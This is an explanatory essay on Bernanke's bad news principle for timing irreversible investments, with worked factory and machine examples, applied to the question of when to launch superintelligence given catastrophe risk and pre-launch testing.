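# The bad news principle and the case for delaying a dangerous technological transition

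## What decision is the principle about?

The bad news principle is a result in the economics of investment about decisions to take an irreversible step now or later. According to the principle, the gain from postponing the step depends only on the bad news that might arrive in the meantime, not on the good news. The economist Ben Bernanke (1980) developed the idea in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* to explain why business investment swings so sharply over short periods. The same reasoning applies outside business whenever a step cannot be undone, there is some freedom about when to take it, and facts bearing on its merits will emerge later.

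Building a factory meets these conditions. A firm can usually delay building a plant, but once it has paid for one, it cannot get its money back if the product sells badly. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) says most investment spending has both traits.

Superintelligence presents the same kind of choice on a much larger scale. The term means AI that far outperforms people across practically the whole range of intellectual work. Its arrival would be a transition, meaning a one-way change to a new technological state, which may bring great benefit or catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the choice of whether and when to make this transition to that of a patient with severe heart disease who can have risky surgery now, later, or never. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will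 probably be fatal, and the danger grows over time.

In Bostrom's models, catastrophe is the immediate death of everyone, and the launch is the single irreversible act that starts the transition. He concedes that there may be no such moment, since AI could spread through the economy gradually, but he uses a discrete launch because it makes the trade-offs easier to see. He expects the same considerations to apply to messier cases, but this is an assumption, and a gradual rollout might differ by being partly reversible and teaching people things along the way.

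### Acting now against the best plan that begins with waiting

Mathematicians call this kind of decision an optimal stopping problem. At each date the decision-maker either acts, which ends the problem, or waits, which involves some loss but leaves the decision open for another period. The rule is to act only when acting beats the best plan that begins with waiting.

To value that plan, the investor works backwards. Bernanke assumes a last date, after which the project is no longer available. On that date the investor has no reason to wait, so he builds if the expected return exceeds the cost. One date earlier, he can foresee what he would do on the last date in each state of knowledge he might be in. For each state, he takes the value of the better option, building or not building, and multiplies it by the probability of that state. The sum is the value of waiting. He repeats this for each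 earlier date, back to the present. The value of waiting is never negative, because an investor who waits can always choose not to build.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple example of the problem from a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A factory will make one widget a year forever. The firm knows today's price, and next year the price will move up or down and stay there. Suppose, for illustration, that the widget sells for 100 this year and will sell for either 150 or 50 from next year, with equal probability. The factory costs 900 whenever the firm builds it, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The firm's three possible plans have these net values in today's money:

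| Plan | If the price rises | If the price falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +700 | −300 | +200 |
| Build next year, whatever the price | +682 | −318 | +182 |
| Wait, and build only if the price has risen | +682 | 0 | +341 |

Waiting is better than building now by 141. A conventional appraisal would still recommend building, because it would only compare building now with never building, and building now is better than that by 200.

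Two quantities explain the difference. The cost of delay is what one loses by acting a period later, ignoring anything one learns in the meantime. Here it is 18, the gap between the first two rows, because the firm gives up a year's sales, worth 100, but saves about 82 by keeping its 900 for another year. The option value is the value of keeping the choice open so that later information can guide it. Here it is 159, the gap between the last two rows, because the firm can decide not to build if the price falls.

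Economists have sometimes conflated these two. Fisher compares the option value that environmental economists use with the one in Dixit and Pindyck's book, and argues that they are formally the same because both equal the expected value of the best choice minus the value of the choice that looks best on present expectations. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, a reply to Fisher, identifies a flaw in his proof. It argues that the Dixit-Pindyck value combines the value of new information with the value of postponement itself, which would exist even without uncertainty. The factory example supports the reply, since the Dixit-Pindyck measure gives 141, after subtracting the cost of delay, while the environmental measure gives 159. The environmental measure is more useful for questions of timing because it separates what one learns by waiting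 from what one loses.

A positive expected value is therefore not enough to justify acting now, and a larger one may not be enough either. If every sum in the factory example were a thousand times larger, building now would be worth 200,000, but waiting would still be better. If instead the price were certain to stay at 100 and the factory cost 1,090, building now would be worth only 10. The firm should still build at once, because it would learn nothing by waiting a year and the value would fall to about 9. More generally, Bernanke writes that it is easy to construct cases where a project with a small positive present value should go ahead while one with an arbitrarily large present value should wait. He calls present value an "unreliable criterion" for irreversible commitments.

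Waiting can be the best choice even when a firm has two good projects. In *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003) consider an investor who can build either a small plant or a large one (their illustration is gas and nuclear power). When the output price is near the level at which the two are equally attractive, the investor does best to build neither yet. At some of these prices he would build immediately if just one design were available, but with both available he waits to learn which to build.

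### What waiting costs in the case of superintelligence

The net value of launching, W, is the expected value of launching, given the evidence at hand, minus the value of never launching. It corresponds to the factory's 200. Bostrom's simplest model measures both values in years of life. He assumes that people now alive have on average 40 years left without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and medicine becomes able to stop ageing. If the probability of catastrophe were one half, launching would be worth 700 expected years and W would be 660. The break-even risk, p*, is the probability of catastrophe at which W is zero. A W of 660 years means that launching is much better than never launching. As with the factory, this doesn't imply that launching today is better than launching next year.

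Delay has two drawbacks. The benefits arrive later, and the world and the people in it remain exposed to the background hazard, h, which is the chance per period that the world, or a person in it, is lost to other causes before the launch. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard of roughly one in 40 a year. Bostrom also expresses the hazard as 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he adds some ongoing risk to civilisation as a whole. Writers on existential risk distinguish a danger that accumulates while a state of affairs lasts from a danger that comes with a single step. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Toby Ord calls the second kind transition risk and that Bostrom, in an earlier book, called it step risk.

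The harm from delay depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's paper considers only existing people, who risk dying of ordinary causes during each year of delay. He says that if all possible future generations also count, existential risk becomes the central concern and individual mortality matters less.

Waiting is not fully reversible either. A patient who dies of heart disease while waiting for a better surgeon has lost the chance to have the operation. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, makes a similar point about climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, which favours waiting for better science, but the warming that happens in the meantime is irreversible too, so a decision tree has to include both.

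### Learning what a risk is, and making it smaller

A delay can help in two ways. According to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delay can beat acting now only if one expects to decide with better information later, or expects the act itself to have become better. The heart patient might learn more by waiting for a scan that shows how dangerous the operation would be for him. Or he might wait for a more skilful surgeon, who would make the operation less dangerous. This second kind of improvement corresponds to what AI researchers call safety progress, a fall over time in the actual risk of launching.

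If the risk will fall at a known rate and nobody will learn anything else, one can set the best launch date in advance. Bostrom argues that no single date can be best once tests may show how risky a system is. One then needs a policy for what to do after each possible result, launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they do not.

His model of testing illustrates the difference. In it, a system with probability r of causing catastrophe fails a test with probability r. Suppose the risk from some system is either 10 or 50 per cent, and the evidence favours neither figure. The best estimate is then 30 per cent, which is also the chance that the system fails its next test. After a failure the estimate should rise to about 43 per cent, and after a pass it should fall to about 24. People have learned something about the system, but it is no safer. Now suppose engineers instead spend the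 same period halving the risk, whichever it was. The estimate drops to 15 per cent, although they still don't know which kind of system they have.

In the testing case, weight the two possible new estimates by their chances (30 per cent for 43, 70 per cent for 24) and the average is 30 again. This is no accident of the numbers. For anyone who revises beliefs consistently, by the rules of probability, the expected future belief equals the present belief. The reason is almost a matter of common sense: somebody who already expects to be more worried next year has grounds for the worry now, and should adopt it now. (Safety progress is no exception. An engineer who expects the risk of a launch next year to be 15 per cent believes that today.)

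Bernanke models an investor's confidence in a project as the share of white marbles in an urn. Each period the investor adds a white marble after a favourable observation or a black one after an unfavourable one. If six of ten marbles are white, his confidence will move from 60 per cent to either 64 or 55, and the average, weighted by how likely he thinks each colour is, stays at 60. With 600 white marbles out of 1,000 the average is the same, but the next marble hardly changes his confidence, so the more he already knows, the less he can learn by waiting a period.

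So nobody can expect the news to be bad on average. A small reassurance may be more likely than a large alarm, as in the test, but the two cancel when weighted by their probabilities. If someone argues for delay because the evidence will probably turn out worse than it now looks, they are arguing that the present estimate of the risk is too low, and the right response is to raise it.

Learning can be valuable even if it leaves the average belief unchanged, because the news can change what someone decides to do. In the OECD chapter's example, the owner of a forest must choose between preserving it and clearing it for farmland, without knowing how valuable the forest will prove to be. Clearing yields 140 either way, while preserving yields 320 if the forest's value turns out high and 60 if it turns out low. An owner who waits to find out can choose the higher payoff in either case, while one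 who commits now will get the lower payoff in one of them. Waiting loses this advantage if nothing will resolve the uncertainty, or if the owner would do the same thing whatever he learned.

"Bad news" therefore has a narrower meaning in the principle than in ordinary speech. It is evidence that would make one regret having launched, because waiting longer or never launching would have been better. Good news is evidence that would make one launch at once. A failed test that raises the estimated risk from 30 to 43 per cent is unwelcome, but it counts as good news if launching at once would still be the best course.

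### Forests, factories and the business cycle

The theory began with two studies of irreversible land development, such as building on wilderness, where the consequences become clearer with time. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can lower its net benefits and justify restricting it, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker. Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion the same year. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives as time passes, whether or not anyone develops the land, an assumption that Michael Hanemann (1985) later called "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The same assumption holds in the factory example, since the price of widgets moves whether or not the firm builds.

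Bernanke applied the argument to the whole economy. In one of his examples, a country that imports its energy learns that the exporters have formed a cartel. Investors there can build energy-intensive machines, which will pay very well if the cartel collapses and badly if it lasts, or energy-saving machines, which will pay moderately in either case. Either kind earns something, while idle resources earn nothing. Yet even investors who are indifferent to risk may build neither for a while, because they would rather wait to see whether the cartel lasts. Once it has lasted long enough to convince them, they rush to build energy-saving machines. Bernanke (1983) published the work under the same title in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, by Yishay Maoz, credits this version with the principle.

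Bernanke's investors can say what they are waiting to find out and what they would do about it. Anyone who wants to delay a technological transition until more is known needs to be able to do the same. For example, a government that postpones the launch of superintelligence to get better evidence needs to be able to say which finding would make it glad it had waited, and how likely that finding is to arrive before the delay ends.

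## What did Bernanke prove, and why does good news drop out?

Waiting for news is worthwhile only if the news might make one glad not to have acted already. Good news never does that, however good it is, so it adds nothing to the case for waiting. This can seem wrong because investors who hold back often say they are waiting for things to improve. Dixit and Pindyck's widget example, this time with the figures from their 1994 textbook, shows how good news drops out of the calculation.

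### A machine that will earn 300 or 100

A machine costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for 200 this year, and next year the price will settle at either 300 or 100, with equal odds. The interest rate is again 10 per cent, so an income of 100 a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 1,000 today.

In *TIØ 1*, lecture slides on finance in energy markets, Siddiqui works out what the firm should do. If it buys the machine now, it pays 1,600, receives 200 this year, and then receives an average of 200 a year, which is worth 2,000 today. The net gain is 600. If it waits and buys only after a rise, it pays the 1,600 a year later (1,455 in today's money) for an income worth 3,000, a net gain of 1,545. The firm has only an even chance of that gain, so waiting is worth 773, or 173 more than buying now. To put a price on flexibility, Siddiqui calculates that a firm able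 to buy either now or next year for 1,980 would be as well off as one that could buy only now for 1,600.

To see what produces the 173, write out both plans with the two possible prices kept apart:

Buy now: 200 + ½ × 3,000 + ½ × 1,000 − 1,600 = 600

Wait: ½ × 3,000 − ½ × 1,600/1.1 = 773

The term ½ × 3,000 appears in both lines because, if the price rises to 300, a firm that bought at once and a firm that waited will both be selling at 300 from next year. The term cancels, so the price of 300 drops out of the comparison. Buying now is better only if 200 + ½ × 1,000, which is 700, is at least 1,600 − ½ × 1,600/1.1, which is 873. The shortfall is the same 173.

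Changing the two future prices one at a time confirms this:

| Price if it rises | Price if it falls | Buy now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 600 | 773 | 173 |
| 500 | 100 | 1,600 | 1,773 | 173 |
| 250 | 100 | 350 | 523 | 173 |
| 300 | 50 | 350 | 773 | 423 |
| 500 | 50 | 1,350 | 1,773 | 423 |
| 300 | 140 | 800 | 773 | −27 |

Raising the good price to 500 adds 1,000 to the value of both plans, so the gap between them does not change. Lowering the bad price to 50 reduces the value of buying now by 250 but does not affect the value of waiting, because a firm that waited would not have bought at 100 either. In the last row, the bad price is only mildly bad, so the firm should buy at once.

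The good price must be high enough that a firm that waited would then buy, which here means about 145 or more. A rise to a lower price would not count as good news in this sense.

Siddiqui also derives a general formula for the price today above which the firm should buy immediately. It contains the size of the possible fall and the chance of it, but not the size of the possible rise. If the price may move by 50 per cent either way, the firm should buy at once when today's price is above 249. If it may move by 75 per cent either way, the threshold is 388. One might put this down to greater uncertainty in general, but the formula gives 388 even if the possible rise stays at 50 per cent. The bigger fall does all the work. (The probability of good news does matter in one way, since with only two outcomes a likelier rise means a less likely fall.)

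### Bernanke's two propositions

Bernanke proved the result for any number of periods and any number of things the investor might learn. His model has one investor and one project, which the investor must build whole or not at all. In each period the investor is in one of a finite number of information states, each representing a different body of evidence he might have by then, and he knows the probability of moving from any state to any other. He uses the evidence to estimate the project's long-run return beyond what he could earn by keeping his money liquid. Building costs are known in advance and never fall. Their increase from one period to the next represents everything the investor loses by delaying, such as forgone output or the expense of building in a hurry.

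In this model, news arrives whether or not anyone builds, and a finished project can't be converted to another use. Bernanke suggests relaxing both assumptions and says that learning by doing could sometimes be a reason to invest.

Let W be the expected return from building now, given the current evidence, minus the building cost. Let Q be the value of waiting, which keeps the right to build later. Bernanke's Proposition 1 is that the investor should build if and only if W is greater than Q. He finds Q by working backwards from the last possible date, when Q is zero.

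Bernanke compares the right to build to a call option, which is the right to buy an asset at a set price, except that here the price rises over time. Building uses up the option, so the project must be worth at least the building cost plus the value of the lost option.

Proposition 2 states the same condition in a form that shows which news matters. Call next period's values W₁ and Q₁. Since the investor can't expect his own estimate of the return to move up or down on average, today's W is simply the average of W₁ plus the rise in building cost that he avoids by building now. That rise is the cost of delay. Today's Q is the average of the larger of W₁ and Q₁, because he will take the better course in each state. Put these two into Proposition 1 and rearrange, and the investor should build now if and only if

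cost of delay > average of (the larger of W₁ and Q₁, minus W₁).

Take the states in which he would build next period. In each of them W₁ is the larger, so the expression in brackets is W₁ minus W₁, which is zero. It is zero whether W₁ is a little above Q₁ or a million times above it. In every other state the expression is Q₁ minus W₁, and these are the only states that contribute to the average. The condition becomes

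cost of delay > (probability of a state in which he would not build) × (average of Q₁ − W₁ in those states).

Bernanke's rule is to invest if and only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. He describes the size of the mistake as what the investor would then pay to get his option back.

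The rule also gives the right answer for the machine, where the loss from delay comes from missed sales instead of a rising building cost. Waiting a year loses 200 in sales but saves 145, because the firm keeps its 1,600 for a year longer, so delay costs 55. The chance that investing now is a mistake is one half. If the price falls, the firm has bought an income worth 1,000 today. Had it waited, it could have bought that income next year for 1,455 in today's money, and it would have refused. The mistake therefore costs 455, and half of that is 227. This exceeds the cost of delay by 173, as before, allowing for rounding.

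Bernanke's name for the result appears in the 1983 version. According to Maoz, Bernanke writes on page 91 of that article that, given the current return, the willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the bad news might be, not on how good the good news might be. Panteghini and Scarpa (2001), in *Incentives to (Irreversible) Investments Under Different Regulatory Regimes*, quote a passage from the next two pages, where Bernanke describes an investor who gives up short-run returns to enter the next period with an option. In deciding whether to do this, the investor "considers only 'bad news' states".

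### A mistake compared with what?

The size of a mistake is Q₁ minus W₁, so a project is a mistake if it turns out to be worth less than the option the investor would still hold if he had waited. That option may be worth a good deal even after bad news, so a project can be a mistake even if it makes money.

Siddiqui extends the machine example. Suppose widgets sell for 300 today, higher than in the original example, and the price can rise or fall by half next year and again the year after. If the price falls to 150 next year, the machine will still be worth 50 more than it costs. But a firm that had not yet bought would do better to wait another year, in case the price recovers to 225, because its option to buy would be worth 398. A firm that had already bought would therefore be 348 worse off than one that had waited, even though its machine would be worth more than it cost.

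This is enough to change the decision. If the price could move only once, the firm should buy immediately at 300, since buying now would be worth 1,700 and waiting about 1,545. With a second movement possible, buying now is still worth 1,700, but waiting is worth about 1,704. This small advantage comes entirely from the branch where the price falls next year. Possible good news in the second year matters here because it makes an unused option more valuable after bad news in the first. How far the price might rise next year still doesn't affect the decision.

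The example also shows how Proposition 2 accounts for news from the distant future, even though it refers only to the next period's states. The option's value in each of those states already reflects everything the investor might learn later and everything he might do in response.

Bernanke extends both propositions beyond all-or-nothing choices, to an investor who can build any amount of capacity and add to it later but never reduce it. The investor should keep building until the cost of delaying the last unit equals the probability that he will have too much capacity, multiplied by what he would then be willing to pay to undo that unit. The prospect of a very strong market doesn't make him build more today, because he can add capacity if that market arrives.

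### Why this is not risk aversion

Bernanke's rule considers only what might go wrong, but it applies even to investors who aren't timid. Everyone in the machine example cares only about the average outcome, and weighs a gain of 100 exactly as heavily as a loss of 100. The asymmetry comes from what the investor can do after the news. An investor who waited can still invest after good news and end up in nearly the same position as if he had committed earlier, but one who committed can't undo the investment after bad news.

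Bernanke makes the asymmetry exact in Proposition 3. The proposition concerns the amount by which building would beat waiting in each possible state next period, which is positive after good news and negative after bad. One probability distribution of this amount is a "negative spread" of another if, for every number below zero, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome that bad or worse, and for some number below zero it gives a strictly higher chance. The definition places no restriction on outcomes above zero. Bernanke proves that if an investor is indifferent between building and waiting, any negative spread will make him wait, provided the cost of delay stays the same.

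Bernanke draws three such spreads. In the first, very good and very bad outcomes both become more likely, which is what people usually mean by more uncertainty. In the second, only the bad side gets worse, and the project becomes less attractive on average. In the third, the good side improves so much that the project becomes more attractive on average. All three make immediate investment less likely. The fifth row of the table above is an example of the third. Both the value of buying now and the gain from waiting are more than twice what they were for the original machine.

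Returns in Bernanke's model can be measured in money or, for someone who likes or dislikes risk, in utility, and he notes that Proposition 3 holds for risk-lovers too. A cautious investor and a reckless one may still choose different dates, because they may disagree about how bad a mistake would be, and so about whether it outweighs what they lose by waiting.

The proof also requires that the cost of delay not depend on the news. Suppose that an extra 100 matters less to an investor the richer he is. Losing a year's sales would then hurt him less after very good news than after moderately good news, so the comparison would depend on how good the good news was.

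### How better returns can stop investment

In Bernanke's energy-cartel example, investors may delay investing even though either kind of machinery would earn something. To build, they give up only the idle resources they convert into machines.

Some illustrative numbers make the mechanism visible. Suppose that the cartel exists this year, has an even chance of collapsing before next year, and will be permanent if it survives. A unit of energy-using machinery earns 80 a year while the cartel exists and 100 a year without it. A unit of energy-saving machinery earns 90 either way. Money next year is worth 90 per cent of the same sum today, which makes a permanent income starting next year worth nine times its yearly amount. The investor then has three choices:

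- Build energy-saving machinery now, which is worth 90 + 9 × 90 = 900.
- Build energy-using machinery now, which is worth 80 + 9 × 90 = 890, since it will earn 90 on average.
- Wait a year and build whichever turns out to be better, which is worth 9 × 95 = 855.

He should build energy-saving machinery at once. Bernanke then imagines that the earnings of energy-using machinery rise a thousandfold without the cartel and tenfold under it, while those of energy-saving machinery rise a hundredfold. With the figures above, they become 100,000, 800 and 9,000 a year. Every machine now earns at least ten times as much as before, with or without the cartel. Yet waiting is worth 490,500, compared with 454,400 for building energy-using machinery now and 90,000 for building energy-saving machinery now, so investment stops for a year.

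Investment stops because the earnings have moved further apart. Multiplying them all by the same number would not have stopped it, because the costs and benefits of waiting would have grown in proportion. An investor who builds energy-using machinery today gains 800 this year, but if the cartel survives, he will earn 800 a year instead of 9,000. Given the even odds of that happening, the prospect costs him 36,900 in today's money.

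The example also shows that whether news is good or bad depends on which investment someone has committed to. The collapse of the cartel is good news for someone who has built energy-using machinery and bad news for someone who has built energy-saving machinery. Someone deciding whether to build energy-saving machinery therefore has reason to consider how much energy-using machinery would earn after a collapse, because those forgone earnings are part of what he could lose by choosing wrong.

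Bernanke says a pause is likely in this example when investors are patient, the cartel's survival is in real doubt, and earnings differ widely. Investors must also be able to expect that doubt to shrink soon.

### Profits that never stop moving

In the machine example, all the uncertainty is resolved within a year or two, and Bernanke's project has a final date. Most later work on investment uses models with no end date, in which profits fluctuate indefinitely. Maoz shows that the bad news principle also holds in such a model.

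In Maoz's model, a firm can pay a fixed cost to enter a market but can never leave. Its yearly profit moves up or down by one level each year, with probabilities that may differ from level to level. Maoz compares entering now with entering when the profit first reaches the next level up. From then on, the two plans earn the same profits, so those profits cancel out of the comparison. Entering now earns the firm the profits from before the rise, while waiting saves it money because it pays the entry cost later, or never if the rise doesn't come. The firm should enter now if the profits it expects to earn during the delay are worth more than the saving.

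Suppose entry costs 1,000. If the firm waits and pays only when the rise comes, its average cost in today's money is 750, given how long the rise might take and the chance that it never happens. Waiting therefore saves 250, and the firm should enter now if the profits it would earn before the rise are worth more than that. The calculation doesn't depend on the height of the next rung or anything above it.

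Maoz proves that the firm only has to compare entering now with waiting for the next rung. If entering now is better, it is also better than waiting for any other rung or never entering. The firm's trigger, the lowest profit at which it should enter, therefore doesn't depend on the profits above it or on the chances of moving between them.

Maoz also offers a second interpretation of the condition, perhaps the most useful one for judging a real decision. The firm should enter only if the project would be worth its cost with profits never able to rise above today's level. This means replacing each possible rise with another year at the current profit, followed by the same risk of a fall. In the original machine example, the firm earns 200 this year, and next year its income has an even chance of dropping to 100 forever or staying at 200 and facing the same odds again. That income is worth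 1,283, well below the machine's cost of 1,600. Siddiqui uses a different method and gets the same figure for the cost below which the firm should buy the machine at once.

The ladder still limits the profit to one step at a time. *Real options and the universal bad news principle* relaxes this limit by covering a broad class of random movements in continuous time, in which payoffs may jump as well as drift. The paper states the rule for when to act in terms of record lows, the worst levels that payoffs reach as time goes on, and presents this as an extension of Bernanke's principle.

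*Investment under Uncertainty* reports an experiment that tested the options model on students and professional traders, including its prediction that investors respond to the bad outcome and ignore the good one. The participants' choices broadly agreed with the model. The proofs don't depend on this result, but it suggests that the rule is closer to practical judgment than it may look on paper.

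### A ceiling that lowers the value but not the trigger

Governments often limit what a firm may earn when it does very well. Such a limit makes the investment less valuable, but Maoz shows that it leaves the firm's trigger unchanged if it reduces only profits above that trigger. The best-known case, which Dixit and Pindyck had already identified, is a ceiling on the price of the firm's product. The third row of the table gives a simple version, in which a ceiling of 250 on the price of widgets lowers the value of buying now and the value of waiting by 250 each, so waiting is still worth 173 more.

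Panteghini and Scarpa apply the principle to utilities, such as an energy distributor deciding whether to build a network for a town. They compare two kinds of regulation. Under a price cap, the firm's price may rise by at most inflation minus a fixed percentage. Under profit sharing, the same rule applies until profits pass a set level, after which the regulator tightens it. They assume profits reach that level only if demand turns out to be high.

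If the firm has to decide now or never, profit sharing discourages investment, and some projects that would go ahead under a plain price cap do not. If the firm can wait a year for more information, the difference disappears, because profit sharing reduces the value of the project and the value of waiting by the same amount. A firm that would build today under one rule would also build today under the other. This result does not extend to a tighter rule that also binds when demand is low. In the continuous version of the model, a stricter price cap tends to postpone investment.

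In Bernanke's result, good news drops out only of the comparison between acting now and acting later. It still affects the project's value, so a firm that can't wait has to take full account of it. For a firm that can wait, whether the good price will be 300 or 500 doesn't help settle when to buy, but the firm should still care, because its right to buy the machine is worth 1,000 more at 500.

The cancellation also depends on what the investor gets for acting early. In 1999, Dixit, Pindyck and Sigbjørn Sødal described investment timing as a choice between a larger net benefit and an earlier one. Maoz points out that this is right for projects that pay a single reward on the day of the investment, but not for those that bring in a stream of profits.

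Suppose a trader can buy a cargo for 1,600 and sell it the same day. Today it would fetch 2,200, and next year it will fetch either 3,300 or 1,100, with equal odds. Trading today brings 600 and waiting is worth 773, as with the machine. But if the good price next year were 5,500 and today's price were still 2,200, waiting would be worth 1,773, and trading today would still bring only 600. The good news counts fully in favor of waiting, because a trader who has already sold gains nothing from the rise. By contrast, someone who bought the machine this year will still be selling widgets at next year's price.

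## What does the principle say about delaying a dangerous transition?

Launching superintelligence is more like buying the machine than selling the cargo, because those who launch early still get the whole benefit if the technology turns out better than expected. So here too, possible good news should not affect the choice between launching now and waiting. Bernanke wrote about factories and energy-saving machinery, and did not himself apply his rule to catastrophes. Applying it to superintelligence also requires his assumptions, which are harder to accept there than for a factory.

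### Carrying the assumptions over

The assumption that the launch is irreversible is the easiest to grant, since nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) give a milder example in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Once secondary schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they prove to harm learning.

It must also be possible to launch later, and nothing can remove that option in the meantime, so the background hazard is zero for now. The actual risk of launching must stay the same, whatever anyone learns about it. This rules out safety progress and leaves learning as the only reason to wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) separate the two in the same way in *Technology Speed Limits*. They study how a regulator should limit the growth of a risky technology, and they first leave out the time that slower growth allows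 for safety research and new laws, to see what learning alone justifies.

News has to arrive whether or not anyone launches. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this learning by waiting, as opposed to learning by doing, where people find out about a technology by scaling it up. Acemoglu and Lensman allow only learning by waiting. They say this is mostly for simplicity, but they also think it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many of a technology's misuses before its full rollout. For superintelligence, the news might be a test result, a theoretical discovery about how such systems come to have goals, or the behaviour of weaker systems.

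The last assumption, and probably the least realistic, is that there is one decision-maker, who will act on the news when it comes. *The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025) begins with the puzzle of why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI, which they acknowledge could end in catastrophe, when standard options theory implies that they should delay.

### The rule for two dates

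Suppose the decision-maker can launch now or at one later date, and the news will arrive in between. Let f be the cost of delay, which here is the benefit of having the new technology for one extra period. Let W be the net value of launching at the later date, given the news. Nobody knows yet what W will be, but one can list the values it might take and how likely each of them is. Writing E for the average over all the possible news, the two plans are worth:

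Launch now: f + E[W]

Wait: E[max(W, 0)]

The zero is there because a decision-maker who has waited and finds that W is negative will simply never launch. Subtract E[W] from both lines, and the good news cancels as it did in Bernanke's proof, leaving only the cases where W is negative. So the decision-maker should launch now if and only if

f ≥ E[max(−W, 0)].

The right-hand side is the probability of bad news multiplied by how much worse launching would then look than never launching. This is Bernanke's rule for the case where the second date is the last.

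Acemoglu and Lensman derive a condition with the same structure from a more complicated model. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. At some unknown date a disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful, and a sector already using it may be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain from using it exceeds the expected loss, which is the current chance of a disaster times the chance of being stuck times the loss from being stuck. If sectors could always switch back, the expected loss would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one.

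### A 20 per cent risk

For example, suppose that a successful launch is worth +1 and a catastrophe −1, both relative to never launching. If the probability of catastrophe is p, then W is 1 − 2p, so launching beats never launching when the risk is below 50 per cent, though the real threshold may be different. If the present estimate of the risk is 20 per cent, W is 0.6.

News will either lower the estimated risk to 5 per cent, with probability 0.75, or raise it to 65 per cent, with probability 0.25. The average is 20 per cent, the current estimate. W will be 0.9 after good news and −0.3 after bad news. Launching now is worth f + 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675, because the decision-maker will launch only after good news. Leaving f aside, waiting gains 0.075, which is the 0.25 probability of bad news times the 0.30 loss from launching after it.

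Whether 0.075 is enough to justify waiting depends on how long the news takes to arrive. If having superintelligence a year sooner is worth 0.02, a decision-maker who expects the news within a year should wait. One who expects it to take four years should launch, because the loss from the delay would be 0.08.

The table shows what happens when the news changes and the present estimate stays at 20 per cent. The numbers in brackets are probabilities.

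| Estimates after which one would launch | Estimates after which one would not | Gain from waiting, before subtracting f |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (0.75) | 65% (0.25) | 0.075 |
| 0% (0.375) or 10% (0.375) | 65% (0.25) | 0.075 |
| 5% (0.8) | 80% (0.2) | 0.12 |
| 0% (0.5) or 40% (0.5) | none | 0 |
| 15% (0.9) | 65% (0.1) | 0.03 |

In the second row, the good news is more informative because it may show that there is no danger at all. This doesn't increase the gain from waiting, because the decision-maker would launch whether the danger was 0, 5 or 10 per cent. In the third row, the bad news is slightly less likely but would reveal a mistake twice as large, so the gain from waiting rises by more than half.

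In the fourth row, the risk is either nil or 40 per cent, nobody knows which, and waiting will settle the question completely. Yet there is no reason to wait, because with these payoffs launching is worthwhile even at 40 per cent. If a catastrophe were three times as bad as success is good, launching at 40 per cent would not be worthwhile, and the same finding would be well worth waiting for. Uncertainty, even when it is large and about to be resolved, is therefore a reason for delay only if some possible finding would change the decision.

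### Which tests are worth waiting for

The same reasoning applies to choosing a test. Suppose there is time for only one test before the launch, and the estimated risk is again 20 per cent. One test has a one-in-three chance of proving the system completely safe; otherwise, the estimate rises to 30 per cent. The other has a nine-in-ten chance of lowering the estimate to 15 per cent and a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 65 per cent, as in the last row of the table.

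The first test might end the argument altogether, but it is worth nothing because the launch would go ahead whatever the result. The second is worth 0.03, even though nine times out of ten it barely changes the estimate. When a launch already looks worthwhile, it makes sense to choose tests that are good at revealing danger.

Bad test results do not necessarily show that a launch would be a mistake. In the earlier example of Bostrom's testing model, the risk was either 10 or 50 per cent, and a failed test raised the estimate from 30 to 43. A second failure would raise it to about 48, and further failures would bring it closer to 50 but never above, because 50 per cent is the highest possible risk in the example. If success is worth +1 and catastrophe −1, no number of failures could show that launching would be a mistake, so nobody should delay to run the tests. They would be worth running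 if there were some chance that the risk was 80 per cent and they could distinguish that case from the others.

### The size of the prize

Unlike the good news about risk discussed so far, the size of the benefits does matter for timing. Larger benefits make launching more attractive whether the news about risk is good or bad, because even at a risk of 65 per cent there is a 35 per cent chance of getting them. News that the risk is low has this effect only in the cases where it arrives.

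Suppose success is worth 2 instead of 1, while a catastrophe is still worth −1. At a risk of 65 per cent, W is now 0.35 × 2 − 0.65 = 0.05. The launch is still just worthwhile after the worst news that could arrive, so the gain from waiting falls from 0.075 to zero. The higher value of success also strengthens the case for launching now by increasing f, since more is lost in each period without it.

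This assumes that the loss stays the same while the prize grows. If a catastrophe also became twice as bad, every value of W would double, and so would the gain from waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that the two tend to grow together, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. In their model, the faster the new technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it, at least beyond a certain date. One reason is that the possible damage grows faster too. The other is that when the technology is improving quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. The result depends on the damage after a disaster outweighing the technology's benefits, which is the case they mainly consider.

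In Bostrom's simplest model, by contrast, people risk the 40 or so years they would have lived anyway, however good success would be, so a larger benefit from success can only favour launching. People who agree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about delay, because they disagree about whether a more powerful technology also puts more at stake.

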